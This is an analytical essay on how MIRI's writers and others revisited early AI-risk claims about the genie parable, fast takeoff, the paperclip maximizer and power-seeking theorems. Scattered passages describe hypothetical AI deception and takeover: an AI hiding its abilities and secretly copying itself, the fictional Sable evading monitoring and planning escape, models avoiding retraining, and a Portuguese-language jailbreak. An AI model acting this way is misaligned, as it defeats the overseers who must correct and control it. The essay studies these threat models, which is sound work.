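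Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's complaints before publication and generally agreed that they were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". This admission covered the complaints as a whole and wasn't specifically about human values. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had joined the phone call that Karnofsky and Tallinn published. He found the talk of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought the concepts most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened.

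Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky within a few months, and dealt only with the idea of an AI that reports. He took the program from the emails and listed four parts of it whose workings nobody had explained:

- understanding the user's utility function
- modelling the world
- planning
- explaining the plan to the user

Yudkowsky called all four "magical", meaning only that they remained unexplained. So he saw an open problem in what Karnofsky had called "just" a human-quality function. He also wrote that making an AI good for people is difficult because of "a gap between benevolent-sounding English and actually benevolent algorithms".

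Yudkowsky wrote this in answer to a careful reader more than a decade before the dispute, so it is good evidence for Barnett's claim about specifying. But it doesn't show that he thought understanding the user would be harder than the other three parts.

An example in the same reply suits Yudkowsky's later account better. He borrowed it from a commenter. A patient asks the machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that the patient will soon die of it and that nothing can be done. It predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would end the disease at no cost and make the prediction of death come true. The machine understands the patient's psychology well, but it goes wrong because its designers had it value accurate predictions rather than the patient's good.

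### The genie that knows

In August 2013 a reader commenting on a post about genies and computer science pointed out that the parable contains no misunderstood instruction. The reader asked who was arguing that a genie that does what you say is easier to make than one that does what you mean. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky hadn't argued that, at least in the parable, and quoted the passage where he explains that the pump doesn't take requests in English.

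A week later Bensinger published his essay about the genie that knows but doesn't care. He probably wrote it because a fair number of people thought MIRI was predicting an AI too stupid to understand its instructions. He quoted two versions of the objection. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a machine that confused "maximize human pleasure" with putting everyone on a dopamine drip would also fail to see that a million amps would fry its circuits, so it would never become dangerous. Someone else accepted that a superintelligence must know what people mean, and concluded that programmers could simply tell it to make paperclips in the way they meant.

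The essay contains evidence for both sides. It shows that people were reading MIRI as saying that AI would not understand. It also shows that MIRI's answer appeared more than nine years before GPT-4, so the answer was not invented in 2023. But that answer applies only to the finished superintelligence, not to the simpler seed that programmers would have to write first.

Loosemore said that Bensinger had misread *him*. He denied having argued that an AI too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. He was objecting to the idea of a machine that can outwit the whole human race but sees no contradiction in making people "happy" by a method they are all telling it to stop using. He asked why a machine that reasons so badly about happiness would reason brilliantly when people try to unplug it.

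Loosemore later wrote a paper on the subject, and in a discussion of it he quoted the genie slogan to his opponents and called it incoherent. By then he knew MIRI's answer and thought it made no sense, so he was disagreeing with it more than misreading it. The person he was arguing with had repeated MIRI's point that the problem lies in the machine's goals, but didn't think MIRI's answer worked either. So people could recognise the argument about caring without being persuaded by it.

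Others still thought the problem lay in the machine's understanding, despite the title of Bensinger's essay. One commenter on the essay suggested keeping an AI in a box and asking it to design a friendly one. The commenter added that people would have to make sure the boxed AI took "friendly AI" to mean what they really wanted. Another replied that an AI capable of this could predict how people would respond to its design, and would offer whichever design led them to serve its own goals.

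The argument about caring had also reached people outside LessWrong by 2016. A blogger on the economics site Econlib (2016) read Yudkowsky as assuming, among other things, that AIs are "not automatically nice", and called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice. The blogger preferred the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, and found it plausible only because governments would build such machines on purpose. Yudkowsky began his reply in the comments by agreeing that only probabilities matter, then discussed how hard it is to forecast dates. He did not start by disputing the blogger's summary.

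### What a common misreading proves

People had learned from folk tales what to expect of genies long before Yudkowsky used one in a parable. Bensinger said in 2013 that readers naturally assume a wish-granting genie is either a malevolent trickster or an incompetent bumbler. A reader could therefore finish the parable believing that the genie had misunderstood the wish, even if nothing in the text supported this.

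The objections from Loosemore and others are weak evidence that the essay's story stated this idea outright. We know about these readers because they objected, and an essay with thousands of readers would attract ten such objectors whether or not its story stated the idea. Ten randomly chosen readers who all held the idea would be much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of readers would take the idea from any story about a genie, and 45% from a story that stated it outright. Finding the idea in one randomly chosen reader would then be 1.5 times as likely if the story stated it, and finding it in all ten would be about 58 times as likely (1.5^10).

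A common misreading is better evidence about how well somebody wrote. If people keep concluding that the genie is stupid, the author has probably picked an example that obscures the point. Yudkowsky offered a partial excuse in his reply to Karnofsky, where he listed prominent thinkers who each thought a different solution to dangerous AI was obvious. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, wanted to merge people with machines. Yudkowsky said MIRI couldn't answer every such idea in advance, and he asked Karnofsky for some compassion. This excuse is reasonable for unusual objections, but less so for one that people raised often.

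We can learn more from which readings MIRI's writers corrected. When people thought MIRI was predicting an AI that wouldn't understand its instructions, Bensinger wrote an essay to say otherwise. When Karnofsky described a utility function that would turn out badly unless somebody took great care over it, Muehlhauser didn't object in the comment Karnofsky quoted. That alone would mean little, since writers can't correct everybody, but Yudkowsky then described the difficulty in much the same way. These exchanges support both MIRI's account of what it thought a superintelligence would know and Barnett's view that MIRI's writers thought specifying human values was hard.

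### Readings remembered in 2023

In 2023 people on both sides also relied on memory, including some who had worked at MIRI. gallabytes's charge about what Yudkowsky had "very clearly thought" is a recollection, and much of Bensinger's confidence about what Yudkowsky would have said in 2008 also comes from memory. By then they already knew what GPT-4 could do and which side their memories would help.

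An insider may also be remembering conversations at work rather than the impression a published essay made. If MIRI's staff often talked about getting an AI to care, someone who had worked there could easily find that idea in the parable. Eric, who knew nothing of those conversations, read it as a story about a badly designed gadget. Insiders' memories may be good evidence of what the writers believed, but they are poor evidence of how strangers understood the text.

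## Have accounts of the early claims about sudden AI progress changed?

MIRI's writers made claims about the speed of AI progress as well as about values. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would build a better machine, which would build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People on LessWrong call a very quick one a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM".

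AI has since improved fast but fairly steadily, and some critics say the old argument for catastrophe needed a sudden jump. Yudkowsky says it didn't. He could be right even if he was wrong to expect a jump.

### Weeks or hours

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that a fast increase in capability was "likely" at some point in the development of AI, by which he meant one that took weeks or hours, not years or decades. The resulting machine would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule).

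In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky placed the sudden jump in AI progress around the point where AIs become able to do AI theory themselves. He thought a slower rise was unlikely because the returns to self-improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. LessWrong's summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which he had posted the day before, makes a stronger claim: if a process that is good at improving other processes starts to improve itself, it should either stall or explode, and the chance of anything like human-scale progress is "unbelievably low". That phrase may be the summariser's rather than Yudkowsky's.

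Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better tools. They produced the computer mouse and a working hypertext system but did not race ahead of everyone else, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that the difference was how quickly a process's output feeds back into the process, and that Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not change their brains.

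A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* objected that if Yudkowsky couldn't make quantitative predictions, he couldn't say that the explosion might take an hour or a day but not six months. The commenter also thought that an AI able to rewrite an AI textbook would be impressive enough to give people years or decades of warning before any explosion.

Other readers took the short timescale seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about OpenAI in 2015, imagined an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to build a ring around the sun. If progress were slow, he expected AIs that "we can tweak and fine-tune until they cooperate well with us". He therefore saw the sudden jump as a large part of the danger.

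### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky gave his most careful statement of the claim in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He begins with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile causes, on average, *k* further neutrons. Adding bricks raises *k* smoothly, but the reaction dies out while *k* is below 1 and grows once *k* passes 1.

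Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late ones, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The relation is

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln *k*,

where *T* is the average length of one round of the reaction. At a *k* of 1.0006 the output takes about 1,150 rounds to double, however long a round lasts.

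Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean the pile as an argument by analogy, but the formula helps show what "fast" depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of self-improvement makes an AI 10% better, so its ability doubles in about seven rounds. If a round takes a year because someone has to build new chip factories, doubling takes seven years. If a round takes a day, doubling takes a week. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the rounds are short because the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to start building nanotechnology.

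He compares this scenario with two others. In the "intelligence fizzle", each improvement makes the next one so much harder that progress soon stops. In the "intelligence combustion", a view he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up economic growth and people have some chance to react.

The paper is more cautious than the blog posts. Yudkowsky defends the explosive scenario at length, but he treats the size of the returns as an open problem and doubts that anyone can calculate them precisely. In his summary, he claims only that an AI might become more capable at a pace people would find fast, which could mean a few hours or a year or two.

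*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It can happen only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this, so a very quick takeoff remains possible even though the extreme case is less likely.

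The 2013 paper also explains why the speed matters. Yudkowsky lists four theses:

- An AI may improve itself very quickly.
- A machine of almost any intelligence can have almost any goals.
- Human values are complex.
- Machines with most goals will seek resources and power.

He writes that the four theses "in combination" make it enormously important whether people can give the first self-improving AI the right goals. From the thesis about speed, he infers that reacting to AIs and restraining them is unlikely to work for long. That thesis was important to his argument. He doesn't say the argument fails without it, but he gives no other reason why restraint would fail. In a paper from around 2006, he had called the possibility of an extremely fast rise in intelligence "one of the most critical points" about AI.

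### The dialogues of 2021

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky comments on an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period.

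Yudkowsky disagreed completely, and expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds are the length of the AI's attack, and he did not say how long the AI would take to become capable of it. But he did expect the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end.

He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors. He wrote that Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile, but only an hour before it had a critical one, and that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but much less than 10% of their impact on the world. He therefore accepted that an AI's design might improve smoothly, but denied that its effects would. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the same point in another of the conversations. Christiano expected AIs to get continuously better at improving AI. Yudkowsky answered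 that at some sufficiently high level "things go whooosh", as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

Yudkowsky also sketched how self-improvement might produce a jump. In his scenario, a company uses an AI on small experiments, then lets the next version work on itself. The company gets excited by the results and gives the AI ten times the computing power. The AI eventually realises it should hide its abilities, and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. He warned readers not to treat this exact scenario as "the lynchpin of Eliezer's whole worldview".

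Yudkowsky gave that warning to guard against readers who would find one implausible detail in the story and dismiss everything else. He didn't say that the argument works without a sudden jump, though someone might quote the warning as an early statement of that view. In the same conversation, he defended the abrupt ending at length.

Yudkowsky has openly changed his mind, though only slightly, about one early claim. He used to say that AI would pass very quickly from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein, because the two are close together on any scale that also includes chimpanzees. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a year before ChatGPT came out, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that this gap was "a little broader as a target than I used to think". His reason was that DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone in the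 world. He also granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a more gradual view.

Ngo said one reason to expect fewer thresholds with AI than in human evolution is that people will do whatever the machines can't yet do, so a machine that lacks one important skill can still be very useful. Yudkowsky replied that this was part of why he expected so little economic impact beforehand, because companies would make money from people assisted by AI and not attempt anything more ambitious. He thought the history of AI would also turn out to contain some odd thresholds, and that it looked smooth only to people who didn't know the story yet.

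### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares say little about the speed of progress in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they discuss it in the book's online supplement. On the page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably." They think it "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed. They write that their conclusion doesn't depend on this, only on AIs continuing to get better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They see the possibility of a fast takeoff as a reason to act soon, because people might not get much warning.

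Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear pile in 2013, 2021 and 2025 to argue that a smooth increase in one quantity can produce a sudden change in what happens. In 2021 and 2025 he also compared humans with chimpanzees. His belief that a sudden takeoff is probable has therefore been fairly steady, although his description of its speed has changed from "weeks or hours" to "unprecedented speed". The belief's role in the argument has changed more, from one of four underlying theses in 2013 to a point that he and Soares called optional in 2025.

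Clara Collier objected to this in the magazine Asterisk. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she calls fast takeoff "a key plank of previous iterations of the MIRI story" and complains that the book gives it two sentences in the introduction. She thinks it is still essential to the argument. The book says that humanity gets only one real chance to align a superintelligence. She takes this to assume that current AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything. If progress is continuous, she argues, even fairly fast progress gives people more than one chance. She reports that Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

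In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply concerning the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Max Harms agrees that MIRI has talked about an intelligence explosion since its early days, but denies that the argument rests on one. He adds that seeing this was one of the most useful things he got from the book. If a researcher at MIRI learned this from a book published in 2025, the earlier texts can't have made it very clear.

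Harms also quotes Collier's first version, in which she called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the discussion under his reply, Collier conceded that this was inaccurate. She had chosen the most extreme of several drafts, and now claimed only that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. The published review now refers to fast takeoff where it used to refer to an intelligence explosion.

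Collier and Harms also disagreed about what the older argument had been. According to Collier, Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that an AI's values would shift suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. Harms wrote, "To my memory this was never the argument." The 2013 paper partly supports each of them. Yudkowsky was worried about such a shift, since one of the two design problems he named was how to build a self-improving AI whose goals stay stable. But he thought this should be possible, though difficult, and said that an AI that starts with good goals won't throw them away.

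### Is the book's own story sudden?

The book contains a fictional takeover by Sable, an AI belonging to a company called Galvanic. Harms says the authors deliberately chose an AI that can't improve itself much until it already controls the planet. Earlier in the story, Sable considers an intelligence explosion but rejects the idea because it doesn't know how to make a smarter successor share its goals.

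Collier thought the progress in the story was sudden anyway. Galvanic lets Sable think for sixteen hours one night, and the authors write that "a new sort of mind begins to think". Sable works out how to change itself through its own training and plans to escape. A commenter replied that Collier had several details wrong. For example, she had said that Sable develops a private language for its reasoning, but Galvanic's engineers had built it to reason in one. The authors also say that Sable's thoughts are not really unprecedented, because models had been caught thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024.

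A third person agreed that Collier had made a mistake but thought it hardly affected her point. Later in the story, Sable's thinking does change into a form that Galvanic can't follow with its monitoring tools, and Sable also becomes more capable. Collier pressed the authors to say whether Sable was only a stronger version of earlier models. If it was, she asked, why wouldn't the lessons of controlling those models help to control Sable?

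The commenter answered with examples of safeguards that had already failed. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped get around the training. Such examples are decent evidence that safeguards often fail when conditions change, but weaker evidence that they must fail at the decisive moment, since developers also learn from the failures.

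Collier's word "discontinuity" covers both a leap in an AI's ability and a smooth rise to a point where the safeguards stop working. The Sable story requires only the second. A river that rises a centimetre an hour can still flood a town suddenly when it reaches the top of the wall. Smooth progress does help, though, because a slow rise gives the townspeople time to build the wall higher if they know where the water is going and have the materials.

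### The argument without the jump

To test whether the jump is a load-bearing premise, meaning one without which the argument no longer supports its conclusion, it helps to write the argument out:

1. People will keep improving AI until it is able to defeat humanity.
2. An AI that powerful will have good goals only if its makers succeed in giving it good goals.
3. An AI with other goals will seek power, and will defeat humanity if it can.
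4. AI will pass suddenly from harmless to able to defeat humanity.
5. So its makers will have no useful practice and no time to react.
6. Without practice or time, they will almost certainly fail to give it good goals.
7. So catastrophe is almost certain.

The first three premises still support a serious conclusion without premise 4. If people build an AI that can defeat humanity, and they get its goals wrong, they lose and can't try again, however slow the progress was. Harms compares this to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers may have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but they have only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

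Premise 5 no longer follows, though, and 6 and 7 depend on it. The makers may have had years of practice on AIs that were nearly as strong. To get back to near-certainty, the argument needs a replacement for premise 4:

4a. What people learn from weaker AIs, in the time they have, will not be enough to get the first dangerous one right.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the makers would fail with probability *p* if they had no practice, and that each earlier generation of AI removes a fraction *t* of the remaining risk. After *n* generations the chance of failure is

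*p* × (1 − *t*)^*n*.

A sudden jump makes *n* zero. The table uses an invented *p* of 95%.

| Useful generations (*n*) | Risk removed by each (*t*) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sudden jump) | any | 95% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 78% |
| 10 | 0% | 95% |

Gradual progress helps a lot, but only if its lessons carry over. Someone who no longer assumes a sudden jump in AI progress but still considers failure almost certain must therefore believe that the lessons will hardly carry over (*t* is close to zero).

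There are reasons to think it might be. In 2021 Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing has a motive to behave well, while one able to hide everything has a motive to strike. Tests on the first AI could then mislead people about the second, even if the second is only slightly more capable. Harms similarly suggests that the first dangerous AI might also be the first to invest heavily in scheming, but adds, "Or it might not!" He says the question is a hard call and that nothing in the argument depends on it. It does seem to matter for premise 4a, although he has other grounds for pessimism, mainly that the problem is very hard and society is handling it badly.

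One commenter under Harms's reply also challenged premise 1, arguing that without a jump there need be no critical moment. People would release imperfect systems, see what went wrong and fix the next ones, while AIs gradually took on more responsibility. The commenter compared this to a world where genetically engineered people slowly become smarter and rise to powerful positions, and no one can name the day they took over. Someone replied that what matters is the first attempt whose failure people couldn't contain, whenever that comes. Another warned that the point of no return might come long before any visible takeover, because people could come to depend on AI too heavily to stop. That would be a route to disaster without a jump, but it is a different argument from the one in the 2013 paper.

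The argument therefore doesn't need a sudden jump to establish the danger, but without one it needs premise 4a to establish near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares understate what the argument needs when they say in the supplement that AIs only have to keep improving until they surpass us, which is little more than premise 1. Collier ended up close to this position. She thought the case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but wrote, "I just can't see the argument that it's certain". Harms liked that line and agreed that the book doesn't show that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He had hoped the book would persuade people that the danger was extreme and worth acting on.

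## Which other writers have restated their pre-2020 texts?

Other writers have also revisited their pre-2020 texts on AI, and at least one was much harder on himself than MIRI's writers were on themselves. The best-known case still involves Yudkowsky and concerns an image that people often credit to Bostrom.

### The paperclip maximizer

Yudkowsky calls the popular version of the paperclip story a distortion. In that version, a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips, and it turns the whole planet into paperclips because that is what the owner said. In his account, people who never asked for paperclips try to train an AI to do something sensible, but it ends up with a goal that looks random to them. The way to satisfy that goal with the fewest resources happens to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Yudkowsky's story is therefore about inner alignment, since the AI never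 adopts its makers' objective, whereas the popular one is about outer alignment.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the paperclip example twice. The first time was to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He wrote that a superintelligence's only goal might be to serve humanity, or it might be something completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, he suggested that this could happen if a "well-meaning team of programmers" made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would then start turning the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories.

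Neither passage contains a factory owner or an order for paperclips. Bostrom doesn't explain what the programmers wanted, but he places their mistake in the design of the goals, and he seems to mean ordinary paperclips. He ends the same paragraph with the warning "We need to be careful about what we wish for from a superintelligence". The popular version has the same moral, so Bostrom gave some encouragement to readers who took the story to be about a careless wish. But elsewhere in the paper he suggests asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so he wasn't imagining a machine too stupid to understand the wish.

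Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips a few months earlier, in a message of 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum on future technology. He described hostile AIs with no humanlike qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and added that this goal seems stupid to us only because of our full moral make-up. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer but must have written it some time before, so we can't tell from the dates who thought of the example first. Bostrom cites two other works by Yudkowsky but credits nobody for the paperclips.

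| Version | Does anyone ask for paperclips? | What goes wrong | What the machine makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2003 | Not stated | Not stated | Paperclips |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Not stated | Programmers make a mistake in designing the goals | Paperclips |
| Popular version | Yes | The AI follows a simple order too far | Paperclips |
| Yudkowsky, December 2018 | No | Alignment fails and the goal is in effect random | Tiny molecular structures that resemble paperclips |

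Yudkowsky's 2003 message is compatible with his later account, but it doesn't include the two details that distinguish that account, the failed alignment and the tiny molecules. He believes he wrote an earlier, fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody has publicly produced one. Someone later searched the Extropians archive and the 21,302 messages of SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky founded, and found no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

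Yudkowsky gave his later account of the paperclips on Twitter in December 2018, almost four years before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to ChatGPT or GPT-4. He had also called the paperclip-factory AI "a silly idea" in a longer description of how an AI project might go wrong. In that description, engineers patch one visible problem after another until the AI learns to predict what they reward and what they don't want to hear. Its final goal grows out of something that was once about a reward counter on a computer chip.

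### Why the paperclips would be tiny

In December 2018 Yudkowsky wrote of "maximum utility per gram". If a machine scores one point for every object of a certain kind, its score is

U = *M* / *m*,

where *M* is the matter it controls and *m* is the mass of each object. The machine can raise its score by getting more matter or by making each object smaller. Suppose a desk paperclip weighs a gram and the smallest thing that still counts as one weighs a billionth of a billionth of a gram (both figures are for illustration). Switching to the small kind then multiplies the score by 10^18, which is far more than the machine could gain by taking over another planet the size of the Earth.

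Yudkowsky has since said that his argument doesn't depend on these objects being small or simple. He guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny "squiggles", his name for such worthless shapes, but admitted that he had never considered the question before that day. His argument depends on the results being worthless even to someone with very broad ideas about what is valuable, so it would apply equally to nickel squiggles the size of a solar system.

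Arbital's undated entry *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine as one that chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Someone who read only that definition would picture ordinary paperclips, but a linked entry defines "paperclip" as any arrangement of matter that we would see as worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective".

### The renamed encyclopedia entry

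Yudkowsky complained again about the popular version of the paperclip scenario on Twitter on 27 October 2022, calling the lesson people usually draw from it "false and not valuable". A LessWrong user called No77e asked in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (January 2023) how this could be right when the example appeared almost everywhere. No77e had met it in Bostrom's book, in a popular introduction to AI risk, and in Rob Miles's videos about an AI that collects stamps, which drew on a blog post by Soares.

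One reader replied that the popular version teaches the wrong lesson if the danger is supposed to be that somebody chose a stupid goal. Another thought it could do real harm, because people rightly conclude that nobody would build a machine to maximise paperclips, and then conclude that AI is nothing to worry about. A third asked why someone trying to save the world would let a popular metaphor mislead people for a decade and then post an unclear tweet about it. Yudkowsky had objected at least four years earlier, but the question is still fair. MIRI's own broom and cauldron, which it was using as late as 2017, is also a story about a machine that carries out a simple instruction too thoroughly. Readers who had learned the subject from the broom would naturally understand the paperclips the same way.

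Editors of the wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, then changed its entry on the paperclip maximizer. The revision history of Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that the old entry credited Bostrom and described an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in its collection. The editors replaced the paperclips in the definition with molecular squiggles and added a historical note. The note first stated as fact that the "originally intended lesson" was about inner alignment. A later edit attributed that claim to Yudkowsky, with the words "Yudkowsky has since stated", and moved the credit from conversations between him and Bostrom to his message on the mailing list.

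The second edit to the historical note was a clear improvement, because it replaced an unproved claim about 2003 with a true report of what Yudkowsky says now. But the rest of the entry, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, last edited in April 2023, doesn't fit its new title. The machine's goal is squiggles in the definition and paperclips a few paragraphs later. The entry still quotes Bostrom on turning the Earth and space into factories, and still concludes that programmers would have to give a safe AI human values explicitly or make it able and willing to infer them. The first option is about specifying values, the lesson that the historical note plays down.

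A critic of the change argued that the two machines are different ideas and that their shared origin is "just etymology". If so, the editors replaced a well-known thought experiment with a different one. The critic seems right, because Yudkowsky can say what he meant by his own message but can't reinterpret Bostrom's paper, and most people learned the example from Bostrom or from somebody who had read him. Another commenter thought the original story was worth keeping for beginners and had seen no argument that squiggles were more likely than paperclips.

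On the whole, Yudkowsky's account helps him. Chatbots that follow ordinary requests sensibly make the factory story look dated, but they don't directly test the squiggle story. He does lose something by disowning the most famous illustration of his own argument. The 2018 tweet makes it hard to accuse him of inventing the account after ChatGPT, but the account lacks a text from 2003 or earlier that contains its distinctive details.

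### Turner's theorem about power

Alex Turner made a much less comfortable reassessment. He first posted a paper on power-seeking in 2019 and later broadened it considerably. The published version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), is about machines that act to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function scores situations much as a utility function scores outcomes. Turner and his colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, "most reward functions" make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open.

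A small example shows what "most" means here. Suppose a machine can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three other states, A, B or C. Take four different rewards and assign one to each of the four final states. There are 24 ways to do this. A machine that cares about the long run will go wherever the reward is highest, and that is "off" in only 6 of the 24 cases. In the other 18, the best plan is to stay on. If staying on leads to *n* possible final states, then

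share of assignments that favour staying on = *n* / (*n* + 1).

With 9 such states the share is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. The machine can reach more states if it stays on, so it doesn't need to fear death or want power for its own sake. The theorem's symmetry allows swapping rewards between states. If an assignment makes "off" the best state, swapping its reward with that of A, B or C gives three assignments that make staying on best.

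The result is about how many reward functions favour power, and it doesn't predict which one an engineer will choose. Most strings of letters are gibberish, but people don't usually type gibberish. The result also describes optimal policies, the best possible rules for acting, and training a real machine may produce something quite different.

A commenter once made this second point to Turner, arguing that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. If the optimal policy for humans is the best possible arrangement of neurons for having descendants, the commenter said, we would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what actual people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added to the exchange that the commenter had been "very right" and that he had been "very wrong to disagree". He called his failure to listen "a serious error"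 that had made his work much less influential.

Turner repeated the criticism on his website when describing a 2022 paper he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli. The newer paper focuses on "retargetability" rather than optimal behaviour. Retargetability is roughly how easily someone can redirect a decision-making process to different goals by changing its parameters. If most of those goals require power, the process will seek power under most parameter values, even if it is far from optimal. Turner considers retargetability more relevant to real machines and now calls the optimal-policy setting "misleading as an alignment frame". He says he has since updated the older paper.

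Turner hasn't withdrawn the theorem. The mathematics is unchanged, the word "optimal" was always in the title, and he still thinks the results are interesting. But he has changed his view of how much they show about the machines people will build. This is a change of mind in the terms used for MIRI's writers, and he presents it as one.

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the AI risk argument, reaches a similar conclusion with less sympathy for the theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines several of them, including Turner's, and argues that they fail to establish that machines with a wide variety of goals will pursue enough power to disempower humanity, which the case for catastrophe requires. In an online discussion of the same problem, one person pointed out that Turner's result is about picking at random from a large collection of agents, not about any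 particular agent. Another accepted this but thought that later work by the researcher Victoria Krakovna came closer to showing that individual trained agents would seek power.

Turner's reassessment therefore gives critics a useful quotation and reduces his credit for a well-known paper, though he gains something by recommending a newer paper of his own. He said he had been wrong to defend the approach, when he could have said, with some justification, that careless readers had ignored the word "optimal".

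### Christiano and takeover

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Paul Christiano describes a failure in two parts. The first is a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they can't. In the second, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence and can end in sudden breakdowns. He thought the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else was "probably not what failure will look like".

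Readers could easily conclude that Christiano didn't expect AI to take over, particularly if they remembered the post's opening and first part. Someone who summarised the discussion of the post felt the need to stress that the systems in the first part are "NOT" narrow or lacking in agency. They might be capable machines that pursue their own goals, even in the version without a dramatic ending.

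In an undated talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano went through several factors that increase the risk of takeover and told the audience that they could remove almost any of them and still be left with some risk. The talk conflicts with the 2019 post only if the post ruled out every kind of takeover. The post's opening sentence rules out much less, since an AI could still gain control gradually, without malice and without surprising anyone.

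This case is weaker than the other two because Christiano made a new argument about takeover rather than saying what his old post meant. He has little to gain from the new argument. If anything, giving a talk with "takeover" in its title makes it harder for him to claim the more moderate position that some readers had found in the post.

### A sceptic who keeps score

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has long argued that people overestimate how quickly AI will change the world. On 1 January 2018 he published on his blog a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. In his annual reviews he reprints the original wording and adds his comments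 beside it.

In one prediction, Brooks said that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) He added that somebody would already be working on it in 2018. In his January 2024 review, he decided that it had arrived in 2023 as ChatGPT and other large language models. He admitted that a year earlier he had expected it to be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

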